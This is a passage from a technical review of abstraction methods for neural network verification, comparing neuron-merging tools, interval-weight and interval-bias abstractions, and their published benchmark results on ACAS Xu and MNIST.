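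NARv needs the rule for freezes because it computes all its bounds on the original network. If it unfroze a neuron while an earlier layer was still merged, the neuron would receive distorted inputs and might exceed the constant that had replaced it. Liu and colleagues prove that both inequalities hold for every restoration the graph permits.

With the graph, the tool may have to undo other steps before it can restore the neuron with the highest profit. Liu, Dong and colleagues criticise the graph for this and leave it out of ARVerifier. They state that their restorations satisfy the same two inequalities, but they give no proof that covers neighbouring layers.

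For merges alone, the tool can allow any order by always computing the weights as if it had merged the later layer first. In the example, this gives a weight of 2 from p to t. Every restoration then lowers the output or leaves it unchanged, but the first abstract network is looser.

### How much to merge at the start

A tool can merge everything the labels allow, or it can stop early, once a sampled input violates the property in the abstract network. Elboher and colleagues expected stopping early to need fewer rounds and be faster. On ACAS Xu, with a limit of 20 hours per query, they found that merging everything was almost always faster. They suggest that the very coarse networks are so easy to verify that the extra rounds add little time. Their comparison counts only time spent in Marabou, their back-end verifier.

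Liu and colleagues later ran the same tool with both strategies on ACAS Xu robustness queries, with a one-hour limit, and obtained the opposite result. For the smallest perturbation, the tool solved 892 of 900 queries when it stopped early and 884 when it merged everything. For the largest, it solved 327 and 233, respectively. The better strategy seems to depend on the queries and the time limit.

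Stopping early works only if the samples include inputs close to violating the property. Random inputs may all be far from a violation, and merging then continues for too long. ARVerifier gets its samples from projected gradient descent, a standard method for attacking networks. The attack starts from a random allowed input, repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that brings the output closer to a violation, and returns it to the allowed region if it leaves. ARVerifier uses the inputs produced along the way as samples. In a test on two handwritten-digit classifiers, most queries ran faster with these samples than with random ones, but Liu, Dong and colleagues show the result only as plots of individual running times.

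ARVerifier also uses the samples to choose which neurons to merge. Its similarity score for two neurons in layer i is

(interval overlap · 2ⁱ) / (difference in sampled values · difference in incoming weights).

Interval overlap is the length of the intersection of the two neurons' ranges divided by the length of their union. The factor 2ⁱ favours merging in late layers. In the three-neuron network, with exact ranges, (1, 0) as the only sample and the layer factor left out, the first and third neurons score 0.5/(1 · 2) = 0.25, the second and third about 0.06, and the first and second about 0.02. ARVerifier would merge the first and third, the pair whose merger raises the output least at (1, 0).

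*CLEVEREST* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) goes further by attacking the current abstract network after every merge and adding the new inputs to the samples. It also corrects a small inefficiency in Elboher and colleagues' algorithm, which returns the network produced by the merge that failed, so the first call to the verifier is bound to find a counterexample. *CLEVEREST* returns the network from just before that merge.

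### Attacking the abstract network first

Zhao and colleagues' larger change is to the refinement loop. Coarse networks usually have many counterexamples, and a gradient attack can find one with far less computation than a verifier. CLEVEREST therefore attacks each abstract network first and restores neurons for as long as the attack finds spurious counterexamples. It calls the verifier only when the attack fails, to check whether the attack missed a counterexample.

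They tested the two changes separately on 90 ACAS Xu queries about distant aircraft, with a limit of three hours each. All 90 properties are true, so every proof needs at least one call to the verifier.

| First abstraction | Loop | Solved | Verifier calls per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge everything | verifier only | 41 | 2.24 |
| Merge everything | attack first | 61 | 1.09 |
| Guided by attacks | verifier only | 55 | 2.49 |
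| Guided by attacks | attack first | 62 | 1.00 |

Either change helps on its own, but adding the other brings little more. The gain from 41 to 61 comes partly from avoiding an error. On 28 queries, the original loop reported that an abstract network had no counterexample when it had one, and Zhao and colleagues did not count these queries as solved. According to the developers they contacted, the error arises when a network contains both very small and very large weights. Merging adds outgoing weights together, so it could contribute to this mixture. The attack avoids the error by finding the counterexample before the verifier runs. On the queries that both versions solved after merging everything, attacking first was only 1.09 times as fast on average.

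On 900 robustness queries, attacking first raised the number solved from 860 to 877 and was about 30 times as fast on average. Almost all of the queried properties were false, and the attack could usually disprove them without calling the verifier. An attack on the original network might have done the same without any abstraction.

### Reusing the previous search

Each restoration changes only a few neurons, but the verifier normally starts over. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (Elboher, Cohen and Katz, 2022) presents a method for reusing some information from earlier runs. It applies to verifiers that make case splits, dividing a query into one where a ReLU is active (its input is positive) and one where it is inactive.

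Suppose v is an increasing abstract neuron, and the verifier has shown that the merged network has no counterexample with v active. The tool then restores v₁ and v₂ from v. Any counterexample x in the refined network is also one in the merged network, because the merged output is at least as high. If v₁ and v₂ were both active at x, v would be active too, because its weighted sum is at least as large as theirs, but the verifier has already ruled this out. It can therefore record that v₁ and v₂ are not both active, and after setting one to active, it can set the other to inactive without a case split. For decreasing neurons, the argument is reversed.

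If the verifier has made no other case splits, the same inequality implies that neither v₁ nor v₂ can be active in a counterexample, because v is active whenever either of them is. The verifier could then set both to inactive. The paper's theorem uses only a weaker result.

The verifier has usually made other case splits too, and a fact carries over only if a guard condition holds. The splits in the earlier layers and in the same layer must match. In later layers, the verifier must have set every increasing neuron to active and every decreasing neuron to inactive. The tool must also undo merges in reverse order. The verifier's code has to change as well, so the method no longer works with unmodified verifiers.

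Elboher, Cohen and Katz compared their tool with the original loop on 1,080 ACAS Xu queries, with a two-hour limit. Timeouts fell from 125 to 102. The new tool was faster on 188 queries and slower on 119, counting differences of up to five seconds as ties. It visited 21.5% fewer search states, but the original loop visited only about seven on average, so there were few to skip. The additional bookkeeping took 82 of the 885 seconds in an average run.

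### Do tighter queries reduce refinement?

Cohen and colleagues try to avoid spurious counterexamples by raising the threshold for the merged network and recomputing it after every restoration. Their tool finished 2,674 queries on ACAS Xu and three digit classifiers, while the original loop finished 1,618. Among queries that both solved, their tool needed fewer restorations on 469 and more on 80. They attribute the gain to the raised threshold.

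This explanation is doubtful, because the raised threshold can prove only properties that already follow from the upper bound on the original network's output. The results are consistent with the gains coming from the bounds. On 900 ACAS Xu robustness queries, the tool finished 397 with the crudest method of computing bounds, as many as the original loop, and 851 with a better method. The claim about fewer restorations also fails on these networks. Among the ACAS Xu queries that both tools solved, the new tool needed fewer restorations on 2 and more on 73, and it was faster on 115 and slower on 272.

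The baseline is also unexpectedly weak, timing out on 501 of these queries. In the residual-reasoning experiments, the original loop timed out on only 116 of what appear to be the same 900 queries, with the same two-hour limit.

### Restoring a neuron or adding a predicate

In all these tools, refinement can only restore distinctions that merging or freezing removed. Refinement for programs can add a new statement about the variables to the model, such as BLAST's `new = old`, which helped to rule out a path for all values of the variables. The scores above take little compute because they use the neurons' values at a single input and need no theorem prover, but they don't ensure that the restored neuron matters at other inputs.

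The toy network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 2, shows a possible drawback of this. Suppose the property is that y never exceeds 3, and a tool has frozen both neurons at their upper bounds, which gives the constant 4. Restoring only the first neuron gives ReLU(x) + 2, which still reaches 4 at x = 2. Restoring only the second gives 2 + 2·ReLU(−x), which reaches 4 at x = −1. The tool has to restore both neurons, and so recover the full network, to prove the property.

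With the predicate "x is at least 0", the tool could bound each case separately and prove the property with both neurons still frozen. Restoring neurons can never produce this predicate, because the predicate divides the inputs and leaves the groups of neurons unchanged. The back-end verifier can make the same distinction with a case split, but by then the tool has restored every neuron, so the abstraction has saved no work.

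## Has merging neurons made verification faster?

Merging saves time only if verifying the smaller networks saves more time than it takes to build them, restore neurons and rerun the verifier. The published comparisons cover NARv, ARVerifier and Elboher and colleagues' original tool, which later papers call CEGAR-NN. CEGAR-NN and NARv gave large speed-ups with the verifiers their developers used, but not with a faster one. ARVerifier still gave a small gain with the strongest verifier in these experiments, mostly by solving a few hard queries that otherwise time out.

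### CEGAR-NN with Marabou

Elboher and colleagues compared CEGAR-NN with Marabou alone on two sets of ACAS Xu queries, with a limit of 20 hours per query. CEGAR-NN started by merging all the neurons that the labels allow.

The first set had 90 queries, two properties on each of the 45 networks. CEGAR-NN solved 58 and Marabou on its own solved 35. On the queries that both solved, the median time was 1,045 seconds for CEGAR-NN and 63,671 seconds (almost 18 hours) for Marabou.

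Some of the 58 may not be valid proofs, because Zhao and colleagues later found that Marabou sometimes missed counterexamples in this loop's abstract networks. Such an error is easy to overlook when the property is true. It also ends the query early, which makes the tool look faster. It is unknown whether such errors affected the 2020 experiment.

The second set had 900 robustness queries, made from 20 inputs for each network and a perturbation of 0.1. Here CEGAR-NN solved fewer queries, 805 against Marabou's 893, but its median time on the queries both solved was 0.026 seconds against 15.07. Elboher and colleagues call this a 99% improvement, but CEGAR-NN might still take longer overall for someone who needs all 900 answers. Saving 15 seconds on each of 805 queries saves about three and a half hours, while 88 more queries that run to the time limit add 1,760 hours. The total saving could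 be larger, because the median doesn't show how long the slowest queries took. The figure of 0.026 seconds also seems to include only Marabou's running time, since merging up to 1,200 neurons would probably take longer.

In the robustness experiment, CEGAR-NN's final abstract networks had 104.4 neurons on average, compared with 310 in the original networks, counting inputs and outputs. They may have been this small because many of the properties were false, and a counterexample from a very coarse network can be genuine. Almost all the properties were false in Zhao and colleagues' robustness experiment. In the first experiment, the final networks had 385 neurons on average, so they were larger than the originals but still much faster to verify.

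### NARv with Marabou and Planet

Liu and colleagues tested NARv on larger networks, using two back-end verifiers, Marabou and an older solver called Planet. One network classifies handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and has two hidden layers of 256 neurons. The table gives the average time for 25 robustness queries at each perturbation, with the number solved in brackets. Each query had a ten-hour limit.

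| Perturbation | Marabou alone | NARv with Marabou | Planet alone | NARv with Planet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 60 s (25) | 100 s (25) | 366 s (25) | 119 s (25) |
| 0.03 | 7,085 s (22) | 972 s (25) | 1,182 s (25) | 260 s (25) |
| 0.04 | 17,063 s (15) | 2,458 s (25) | 1,143 s (25) | 454 s (25) |
| 0.05 | 28,465 s (7) | 8,057 s (20) | 1,276 s (25) | 586 s (25) |

The largest reductions, 86.3% for Marabou and 78.0% for Planet, both occur at a perturbation of 0.03. These averages appear to count an unsolved query as ten hours, so they understate how long Marabou alone would have needed. At the smallest perturbation, NARv made Marabou slower. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not help with very easy queries and suggest first trying a method that needs less computation.

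The choice of verifier mattered as much as the merging. At perturbations of 0.04 and 0.05, Planet alone was faster than NARv with Marabou and solved at least as many queries. The other network has six hidden layers of 100 neurons and classifies small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. On this network, Planet was the weaker verifier, solving 1 of 48 queries alone and 21 with NARv, while Marabou solved 16 alone and 34 with NARv. NARv therefore solved many queries that neither verifier could solve alone, which is the strongest evidence in its favour.

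Liu and colleagues also ran NARv, again with Marabou, on the ACAS Xu robustness queries they had used to compare CEGAR-NN's two merging strategies. NARv solved 881 to 893 of the 900 queries at each of four perturbations, whereas CEGAR-NN solved at most 327 at the largest perturbation. CEGAR-NN's average times were 13 to 28 times as long as NARv's. (Liu and colleagues report "11.6–26.6 times faster" because they subtract one from each ratio.) They did not run Marabou alone on these queries, so the experiment shows that NARv is better than CEGAR-NN, but not that merging helps on ACAS Xu.

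They chose Marabou because they considered it the most efficient of the 13 tools in the 2021 round of VNN-COMP, the field's annual competition. However, α,β-CROWN won the award for the highest score (VNN-COMP, 2021).

### ARVerifier with α,β-CROWN

Liu, Dong and colleagues combined ARVerifier with α,β-CROWN, as well as with Marabou and another complete verifier, VeriNet. They used 336 queries and a limit of 30 minutes each. Of these, 186 were ACAS Xu properties and 150 were robustness queries on MNIST classifiers with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons. The results with α,β-CROWN were:

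| Queries | Solved, α,β-CROWN alone | Average time | Solved, with ARVerifier | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu (186) | 186 | 7.88 s | 186 | 9.52 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.02 (25) | 25 | 0.39 s | 25 | 2.18 s |
| MNIST, 2 layers, 0.05 (25) | 25 | 0.31 s | 25 | 3.26 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.02 (25) | 25 | 1.26 s | 25 | 5.37 s |
| MNIST, 4 layers, 0.05 (25) | 19 | 497.07 s | 21 | 421.48 s |
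| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.02 (25) | 24 | 77.02 s | 25 | 51.75 s |
| MNIST, 6 layers, 0.05 (25) | 12 | 941.30 s | 16 | 838.19 s |

In total, ARVerifier solved 323 queries in 34,826 seconds, and α,β-CROWN alone solved 316 in 39,399 seconds. The paper reports this as an 11.61% reduction in time.

The reduction comes entirely from timeouts. In the first four rows, where both versions solved all 261 queries, ARVerifier took 2,041 seconds and α,β-CROWN alone took 1,515. In the other three rows, ARVerifier solved seven more queries than α,β-CROWN alone. If each timeout counts as the full 1,800 seconds, which fits the figures in the table, those seven queries added 12,600 seconds to α,β-CROWN's total, more than the overall difference of 4,573 seconds.

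Excluding timeouts, α,β-CROWN alone took about 3,400 seconds on the queries it solved, and ARVerifier took about 11,400. This comparison is unfair to ARVerifier, because its total includes hard queries that α,β-CROWN could not solve. But on the six-layer network at a perturbation of 0.05, α,β-CROWN averaged about 11 seconds on the 12 queries it solved. This suggests that a better way to use merging is to run α,β-CROWN alone for a minute or two and merge neurons only if that fails.

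The seven extra queries could be due to chance, since a small change to a network can change the order of the search and let the verifier finish a query within the time limit. The results with the other verifiers make this less likely. Across the three verifiers and seven groups of queries, ARVerifier solved more queries in 13 of the 21 comparisons and the same number in the other eight.

A more serious concern is that Liu, Dong and colleagues ran their experiments with default parameters. They write that α,β-CROWN needs manual tuning to get the best results on networks of different sizes, and they leave it out of their comparison between merging tools for this reason. With tuning, α,β-CROWN might have solved some of the seven queries without merging.

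### All three tools with VeriNet

For the comparison between merging tools, Liu, Dong and colleagues ran all three with VeriNet on the same 336 queries. They report VeriNet's own results in a separate table. Putting the two together shows how much the older tools depended on a slow verifier:

| Configuration | Queries solved | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| VeriNet alone | 302 | 63,279 s |
| CEGAR-NN with VeriNet | 301 | 96,826 s |
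| NARv with VeriNet | 306 | 65,152 s |
| ARVerifier with VeriNet | 315 | 51,445 s |

CEGAR-NN's speed-up disappeared when its verifier was changed to VeriNet. It solved one query fewer than VeriNet alone and took 53% longer. On ACAS Xu, where it had originally succeeded, it averaged 84 seconds per query, compared with 6 for VeriNet alone. NARv performed about as well as VeriNet alone, solving four more queries in 3% more time. ARVerifier solved 13 more queries than VeriNet alone in 18.70% less time, although it too was slower on ACAS Xu and the two-layer network. The developers of ARVerifier ran all of these experiments, and an independent comparison might be less favourable to it.

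Liu, Dong and colleagues also state in their abstract that ARVerifier improves efficiency by 26.64% over NARv and by 46.87% over CEGAR-NN, but these percentages have different bases. ARVerifier took 13,707 seconds less than NARv, and the 26.64% is that difference as a share of ARVerifier's own time. It took 45,381 seconds less than CEGAR-NN, and the 46.87% is that difference as a share of CEGAR-NN's time. As a share of NARv's time, the first reduction is 21.04%.

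### Are the abstract networks smaller?

Merging hardly shrank the networks in the VeriNet experiment, although all three papers present it as a way to do so. The next table compares the number of hidden neurons in the original networks with the average number after the initial merging. Where there are two figures, they are for perturbations of 0.02 and 0.05.

| Network | Original | ARVerifier | NARv | CEGAR-NN |
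|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 267 | 274 | 986 |
| MNIST, 2 layers | 512 | 560, 490 | 533, 463 | 1,834, 1,743 |
| MNIST, 4 layers | 1,024 | 998, 987 | 1,132, 965 | 2,453, 2,489 |
| MNIST, 6 layers | 1,536 | 1,484, 1,473 | 1,684, 1,379 | 4,962, 4,627 |

On the four-layer network, ARVerifier removed at most 4% of the neurons. Merging did little more than offset the neurons added by duplication. CEGAR-NN, which makes more copies, produced abstract networks two to four times as large as the originals. All these sizes were measured before refinement, which can only add neurons.

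In NARv's own ACAS Xu experiment, the networks on which it reached an answer averaged 210 to 271 hidden neurons, compared with 684 to 887 for CEGAR-NN on the same queries. CEGAR-NN's averages were far higher than the 385 and 104.4 in Elboher and colleagues' experiments. The time limits, queries and merging strategies differed, and each average covers only solved queries, so the figures are not directly comparable.

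A 4% reduction is unlikely to explain why ARVerifier solved 16 queries on the four-layer network at a perturbation of 0.05 while VeriNet alone solved 11. A better explanation may be that neuron count is a poor measure of difficulty. A verifier needs a case split only for an unstable neuron, one whose weighted sum can be negative or positive over the allowed inputs. Merging can make neurons stable. The weighted sum of a merged increasing neuron is at least as large as those of the neurons it replaces, so if one of them was always active, the merged neuron is too. Likewise, a merged decreasing neuron is always inactive if one of the neurons it replaces was. A frozen neuron is a constant and needs no case split.

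Copies of a neuron also add less work than the same number of distinct neurons would. All copies have the same input, so when a verifier fixes the sign of that input for one copy, it fixes the sign for the others too. A network with 385 neurons, many of them copies, could therefore need fewer case splits than the original with 310. Elboher and colleagues similarly suggest that their larger networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons remained merged.

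None of the three evaluations tests this explanation, because they report the number of neurons but not the number of unstable neurons or case splits. They also lack a control that runs the verifier on the duplicated network before any merging, so some of the gain could come from other preprocessing, such as the neuron bounds that NARv and ARVerifier compute or the gradient attack that ARVerifier runs first.

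### Do the leading verifiers merge neurons?

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) compares seven tools on cloud machines of equal cost. The regular track had 16 benchmarks, and the best tool on each received 100 points. α,β-CROWN won with 1,566.9 points, followed by NeuralSAT with 1,430.2, PyRAT with 1,228.4 and CORA with 987.2. When the organisers allowed a small rounding error in counterexamples, α,β-CROWN scored the maximum of 1,600, and the first four places stayed the same.

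None of the seven teams mentions merging neurons in the description of its tool. Several use "abstraction" to mean enclosing the possible values of the neurons in simpler sets, which does not reduce the number of neurons. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the best tools are converging on one design, which computes linear bounds for the neurons on a graphics processor and, when those bounds are too loose, divides the query into cases. Marabou, Planet and VeriNet are not among the seven ranked tools.

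*VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced the next round for 24 and 25 July 2026 in Lisbon. The 2025 report appeared in December, five months after that year's competition, so the full 2026 report may not appear before the end of the year.

The competition networks are also much larger than those in the merging experiments. The largest network in the three papers, a six-layer MNIST classifier, has about half a million parameters. The competition's image classifiers for the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet datasets have between 2.5 and 3.8 million, and its largest network, VGG-16, has 138 million. Parameter counts can overstate the difficulty, since some VGG-16 queries change only a single pixel. But these competition networks also contain convolutional layers, and the CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet ones have connections that skip layers, whereas NARv and ARVerifier ran only on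 fully connected networks. ACAS Xu is the only benchmark used in both the competition and all three merging papers. Its networks have only about 13,000 parameters each, and ARVerifier made α,β-CROWN slower on them.

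## What is gained by giving merged neurons ranges instead of single weights?

The maximum-weight rule gives only an upper bound on a single output, and it requires copying neurons so that each has a fixed direction. *Abstraction based Output Range Analysis for Neural Networks* (Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal, 2020) avoids both restrictions by giving abstract neurons intervals instead of single weights. For a given input, the abstract network's output is the set of all results that can be produced by picking one number from each interval and computing as usual. This set always contains the original network's output.

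Any neurons in the same hidden layer may merge. If A is a group of n neurons and B is a group in the next layer, the weight from A to B becomes the interval

[n · min w(a,b), n · max w(a,b)],

where the minimum and maximum run over all a in A and b in B. The bias of B becomes the smallest interval that contains its members' biases, without the factor n.

In the earlier three-neuron example, the first two neurons have incoming weights (1, −2) and (4, −1) and outgoing weights of 4 each. Merging them gives a neuron with incoming intervals [1, 4] and [−2, −1] and an outgoing weight of 2 · 4 = 8. At the input (1, 0), the merged neuron's value lies between 1 and 4, so the output lies between 8 and 32. The true output is 4 · 1 + 4 · 4 = 20.

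The factor n is needed because one merged neuron supplies the contributions of n original neurons. Without it, the range in the example would be 4 to 16, which does not include 20. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal give a similar counterexample, in which the original network returns 2 and the unscaled abstract network can return only 1.

### Why the range contains the true output

The proof uses the fact that, for any input, one can choose numbers from the intervals so that every abstract neuron's value equals the average of its members' true values. The tool does not merge input or output neurons, so for an output neuron this average is the true output.

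The claim holds for the inputs. Suppose it holds up to some layer, and let a group in that layer have n members with true values v₁, …, vₙ and average v̄. A neuron q in the next layer receives Σ wⱼvⱼ from them in the original network. The abstract neuron has the value v̄, so it must send the same amount through a single weight, w = Σ wⱼvⱼ / v̄. No vⱼ is negative, because they are ReLU outputs, so Σ wⱼvⱼ lies between min(wⱼ) · n·v̄ and max(wⱼ) · n·v̄. Dividing by v̄ puts w between n · min(wⱼ) and n · max(wⱼ), which is the interval the construction provides. (If v̄ is zero, every vⱼ is zero and any weight will do.)

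If q has itself been merged with other neurons, then by the previous step, one choice of weights and bias gives the abstract neuron the smallest true value in q's group, and another gives it the largest. As the weights and bias move gradually from the first choice to the second, they stay inside their intervals and the neuron's value changes continuously, so at some point it equals the group's average. This completes the step to the next layer.

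In the example, the members have the values 1 and 4 at (1, 0), which average 2.5. The weight 2.5 lies in [1, 4], and 8 · 2.5 = 20. Another input may need a different weight, so usually no fixed choice of weights reproduces the original network on every input.

Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal do not refine their groups, but the same argument shows that refinement would work. Splitting a group never widens the output range and can narrow it, because the coarser network can always reproduce the finer one's output by giving the merged neuron the average of the two parts' values, weighted by their sizes.

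### How loose the ranges are

On the two neurons above, the maximum-weight rule gives 8 · 4 = 32 at (1, 0), which matches the upper end of the range only because the outgoing weights are equal. If the outgoing weights were 6 and 2, the true output would be 14. The maximum-weight rule would add the two weights and still give 32, while the interval rule would double the weight range [2, 6] and give an output range of 4 to 48.

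Merging neurons whose outgoing weights have opposite signs loses even more precision. With weights of 4 and −4, the true output is −12, but the interval network returns the range −32 to 32. The maximum-weight rule never merges such a pair, because one neuron is increasing and the other decreasing. An interval network needs no duplicated neurons, but it allows merges that lose far more precision. It also bounds every output from both sides, so a verifier can compare the scores of several classes without adding neurons.

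Manino, Bessa and Cordeiro (2022) compared the two methods directly in *Towards Global Neural Network Abstractions with Locally-Exact Reconstruction*. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons to follow a curve in one variable, then reduced the layers to 9 and 55 ReLUs. Both methods left a large margin around the curve. Their method, GINNACER, also gives bounds that hold for every input, but it aligns the merged layers so that the upper and lower bounds meet at one chosen input. They report that its bounds are several orders of magnitude tighter than those of the other two methods. They measured only the width of the bounds, so we don't know how many more properties a verifier could prove with GINNACER.

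### Solving an interval network

Most verifiers are designed for fixed weights, so an interval network needs its own back-end. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal translate the network into a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. If a neuron's value u is not negative, a weight between l and h can contribute anything from l·u to h·u, so the program needs only these two bounds. Making each weight a variable would instead create products of weights and neuron values, which are not linear.

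For an abstract neuron t with incoming values uₚ, weight intervals [lₚ, hₚ] and bias interval [b, b′], the constraints are:

- t ≥ 0
- t ≥ Σ lₚuₚ + b
- t ≤ Σ hₚuₚ + b′ + M·q
- t ≤ M·(1 − q)

Here q is 0 or 1, and M is larger than any value that can occur. When q = 0, t lies between the lowest and highest possible weighted sums. When q = 1, t must be zero, which the second constraint allows only if the lowest sum is not positive. The solver then maximises and minimises each output. Each abstract neuron has one q, so merging neurons reduces the number of on-off combinations.

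Negative inputs cause trouble here too, this time in the constraints. The containment proof allows negative inputs because each input is a group of one, but the constraints don't account for the fact that multiplying an interval by a negative u swaps its ends. In the toy network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), merging gives the incoming interval [−1, 1]. At x = −1 the constraints require t ≥ 1 and t ≤ −1 + M·q. This forces q to be 1, which requires t to be zero and contradicts t ≥ 1. The solver therefore leaves out this input and every other negative one, so the computed range may be too narrow. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal state that the encoding is correct for all values, and they tested it on ACAS Xu, where some inputs can be negative.

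Manino and colleagues' method needs non-negative values, so they replace each input x with two neurons, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), and give them the weights w and −w wherever x had the weight w. Since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), the network's output does not change. This replacement also works with the maximum-weight rule, which then gives 3·|x| on the toy network. That is at most 6 for x between −1 and 2, whereas shifting the input gave a bound of 12. The replacement adds two ReLUs for every input, which Manino and colleagues think may be too many for images.

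Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal report an experiment on one ACAS Xu network and say that several others behaved similarly. They randomly grouped the neurons into 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 abstract neurons (presumably in each layer, since there are six hidden layers), with 30 groupings for each size. The solver, Gurobi, did not finish on the original network but did on the abstract ones. As the number of abstract neurons grew, the running time rose steeply and the upper bound on the output fell, most sharply at the smallest sizes. With 2 abstract neurons, the bound varied by a factor of two depending on the grouping.

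These results show that merging makes the computation feasible, but not that the bounds are useful. Prabhakar and Rahimi Afzal do not compare the bounds with the network's true maximum or use them to prove a property. The lower bound was 0 in every run, and it could not have been lower because their definition also applies ReLU to the output. The experiment therefore gives no evidence about the value of having bounds on both sides.

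### Which activation functions allow merging

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2020), in *Abstract Neural Networks*, generalise the construction in two directions. They allow activation functions other than ReLU, and they allow sets of weights other than intervals. They prove that merging is sound if the activation function meets two conditions:

- It never returns a negative value.
- For any inputs a₁ ≤ … ≤ aₙ, some b between a₁ and aₙ satisfies f(b) = (f(a₁) + … + f(aₙ)) / n.

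The second condition holds for every continuous function. The averaging proof needs this condition because the merged neuron must be able to reach the average of its members.

The counterexample for the first condition has one input x, two hidden neurons h₁ = f(x) and h₂ = f(−x), and three outputs, h₁ + h₂, h₁ and h₂. Merging the hidden neurons gives the incoming weight interval [−1, 1] and the outgoing weight intervals [2, 2], [0, 2] and [0, 2]. If f is ReLU and x = 1, the true outputs are 1, 1 and 0. The abstract network reproduces them when the merged neuron's value is 0.5 and the outgoing weights are 2, 2 and 0.

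Let f be a Leaky ReLU, which halves negative values where ReLU would set them to zero. The hidden values become 1 and −0.5, and the outputs become 0.5, 1 and −0.5. The abstract network has only one hidden neuron and no negative outgoing weights, so its outputs cannot have opposite signs, and it cannot produce the true output.

A jump in the activation function causes a similar failure. Suppose f returns its input when the input is at least 1 and returns 0 otherwise. At x = 1 the true outputs are again 1, 1 and 0. The merged neuron can be only 0 or 1, so the first output can be only 0 or 2, not 1. Sotoudeh and Thakur prove that if an activation function returns both positive and negative values, or violates the second condition, merging is unsound for some network and some grouping. This holds for any representation of the weights that is at least as precise as intervals.

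For activation functions that can be negative, the method adds a constant to every activation and corrects for it in the next layer. The same change makes the maximum-weight rule sound for tanh. In the Leaky ReLU example with x between −1 and 1, adding 0.5 turns the hidden values into 1.5 and 0, which average 0.75. The weights 2, 2 and 0 then give 1.5, 1.5 and 0, and subtracting 1, 0.5 and 0.5 to correct for the added constant gives 0.5, 1 and −0.5.

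Neither condition requires the function to be monotonic, which is an advantage over the maximum-weight rule. GELU is continuous and bounded below, so the theorem covers it after a shift. The framework does not cover attention or max-pooling, because neither acts on each neuron separately.

The other generalisation keeps relations between weights. Suppose two neurons have incoming weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and outgoing weights of 1. At the input (1, 1) both neurons equal 1, so the true output is 2. Intervals allow both incoming weights of the merged neuron to be 0, or both to be 1, so the output ranges from 0 to 4. An octagon can also limit the sum and the difference of two weights. Here it requires the incoming weights to add up to 1, so the output is exactly 2. Polyhedra, which allow any linear constraints, are more precise still.

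The set must be convex, so that it contains every point between any two of its points, or the tool cannot simply combine the original weights. If the tool kept only the weights 1 and −1 in the ReLU example, the merged neuron could never be 0.5. More precise sets also make the back-end's task harder, because using only the two ends of each interval no longer captures the relations between weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur provide code but leave the effect on verification time to future work.

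### Moving the ranges into the biases

Interval weights stay wide even when the query allows very few inputs. In the first example, the output range at the single point (1, 0) is already 8 to 32. Other methods also return a set that encloses the true output, and *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) lists a 2022 method by Boudardara and colleagues among them. The method in *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (Ladner and Althoff, 2023) instead keeps every weight a single number and uses the query's input set to make the ranges small.

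Their method first computes a lower bound lⱼ and an upper bound uⱼ for each neuron in a layer over the allowed inputs. It then selects a group of neurons with similar bounds, deletes them, and adds to the bias of each neuron in the next layer the interval

Σ wⱼ · [lⱼ, uⱼ],

with the sum running over the deleted neurons. Whatever they would have contributed on an allowed input lies in this interval, so the abstract output contains the true one, whatever activation function the neurons use, as long as it acts on each neuron separately. The method amounts to a two-sided version of NARv's Freeze.

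With both inputs between 0 and 1, the two neurons of the example range from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 4. Deleting them leaves an interval-bias network with the output interval 4 · [0, 1] + 4 · [0, 4] = [0, 20]. Its upper end is the true maximum, while the interval-weight network reaches 32. But the interval-bias network returns the same interval for every input. At (0, 1), where the true output is 0, it still returns [0, 20], while the interval-weight network returns exactly 0.

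Interval biases suit local robustness queries better than interval weights do, because these queries allow only small changes to the input. If x₁ lies between 0.9 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 0.1, interval biases give an output range of 16.8 to 20, which is exact, while interval weights give 5.6 to 32.

As Bassan and colleagues restate it, the construction's error depends on how wide each deleted neuron's range is, not on how similar the ranges are. A neuron fixed at 0.2 and another fixed at 0.9 could therefore be merged without any loss. The best candidates for merging are neurons that barely change over the allowed inputs, such as sigmoid neurons whose output is always close to 1.

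Ladner and Althoff report that their method reduces the number of neurons to a fraction of the original with little loss of precision, and that verification time falls similarly. The method builds the smaller network during verification and tunes its parameters automatically. For convolutional networks, it uses the similarity of neighbouring pixels. They believe it is the first sound reduction for any element-wise activation function, although Sotoudeh and Thakur's framework already covered sigmoid and tanh. The method is part of CORA, the verifier that came fourth in the 2025 competition.

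### Proofs that a separate program can check

Interval biases also remove the need for a special back-end. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production* (Elboher and colleagues), the proposal for two-part proofs, uses this merging step and describes two ways to pass the intervals to Marabou. One replaces the equation for a neuron's weighted sum with two inequalities, one for each end of the bias interval. The other adds an input variable for each interval bias, restricts it to the interval, and connects it to the neuron with a weight of 1.

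The abstraction is easy to check because its construction is simple. Given the original query and the abstract network, the checker goes through the layers in order and confirms that the remaining weights are copies of the original ones and that each bias interval equals the deleted weights multiplied by the deleted neurons' bounds. Marabou can already produce the other part of the proof, which covers the abstract network. These proofs record Marabou's case splits and can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, so Elboher and colleagues expect a smaller network to give a shorter proof.

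An error in their worked example shows why such checks are useful. Three deleted neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and the outgoing weights 1, 1 and −5, so the bias interval should be −0.55 to −0.45. The inequalities printed for Marabou use −0.05 and 0.45 instead, and a program that recomputed the interval would reject them.

### Explanations computed on smaller networks

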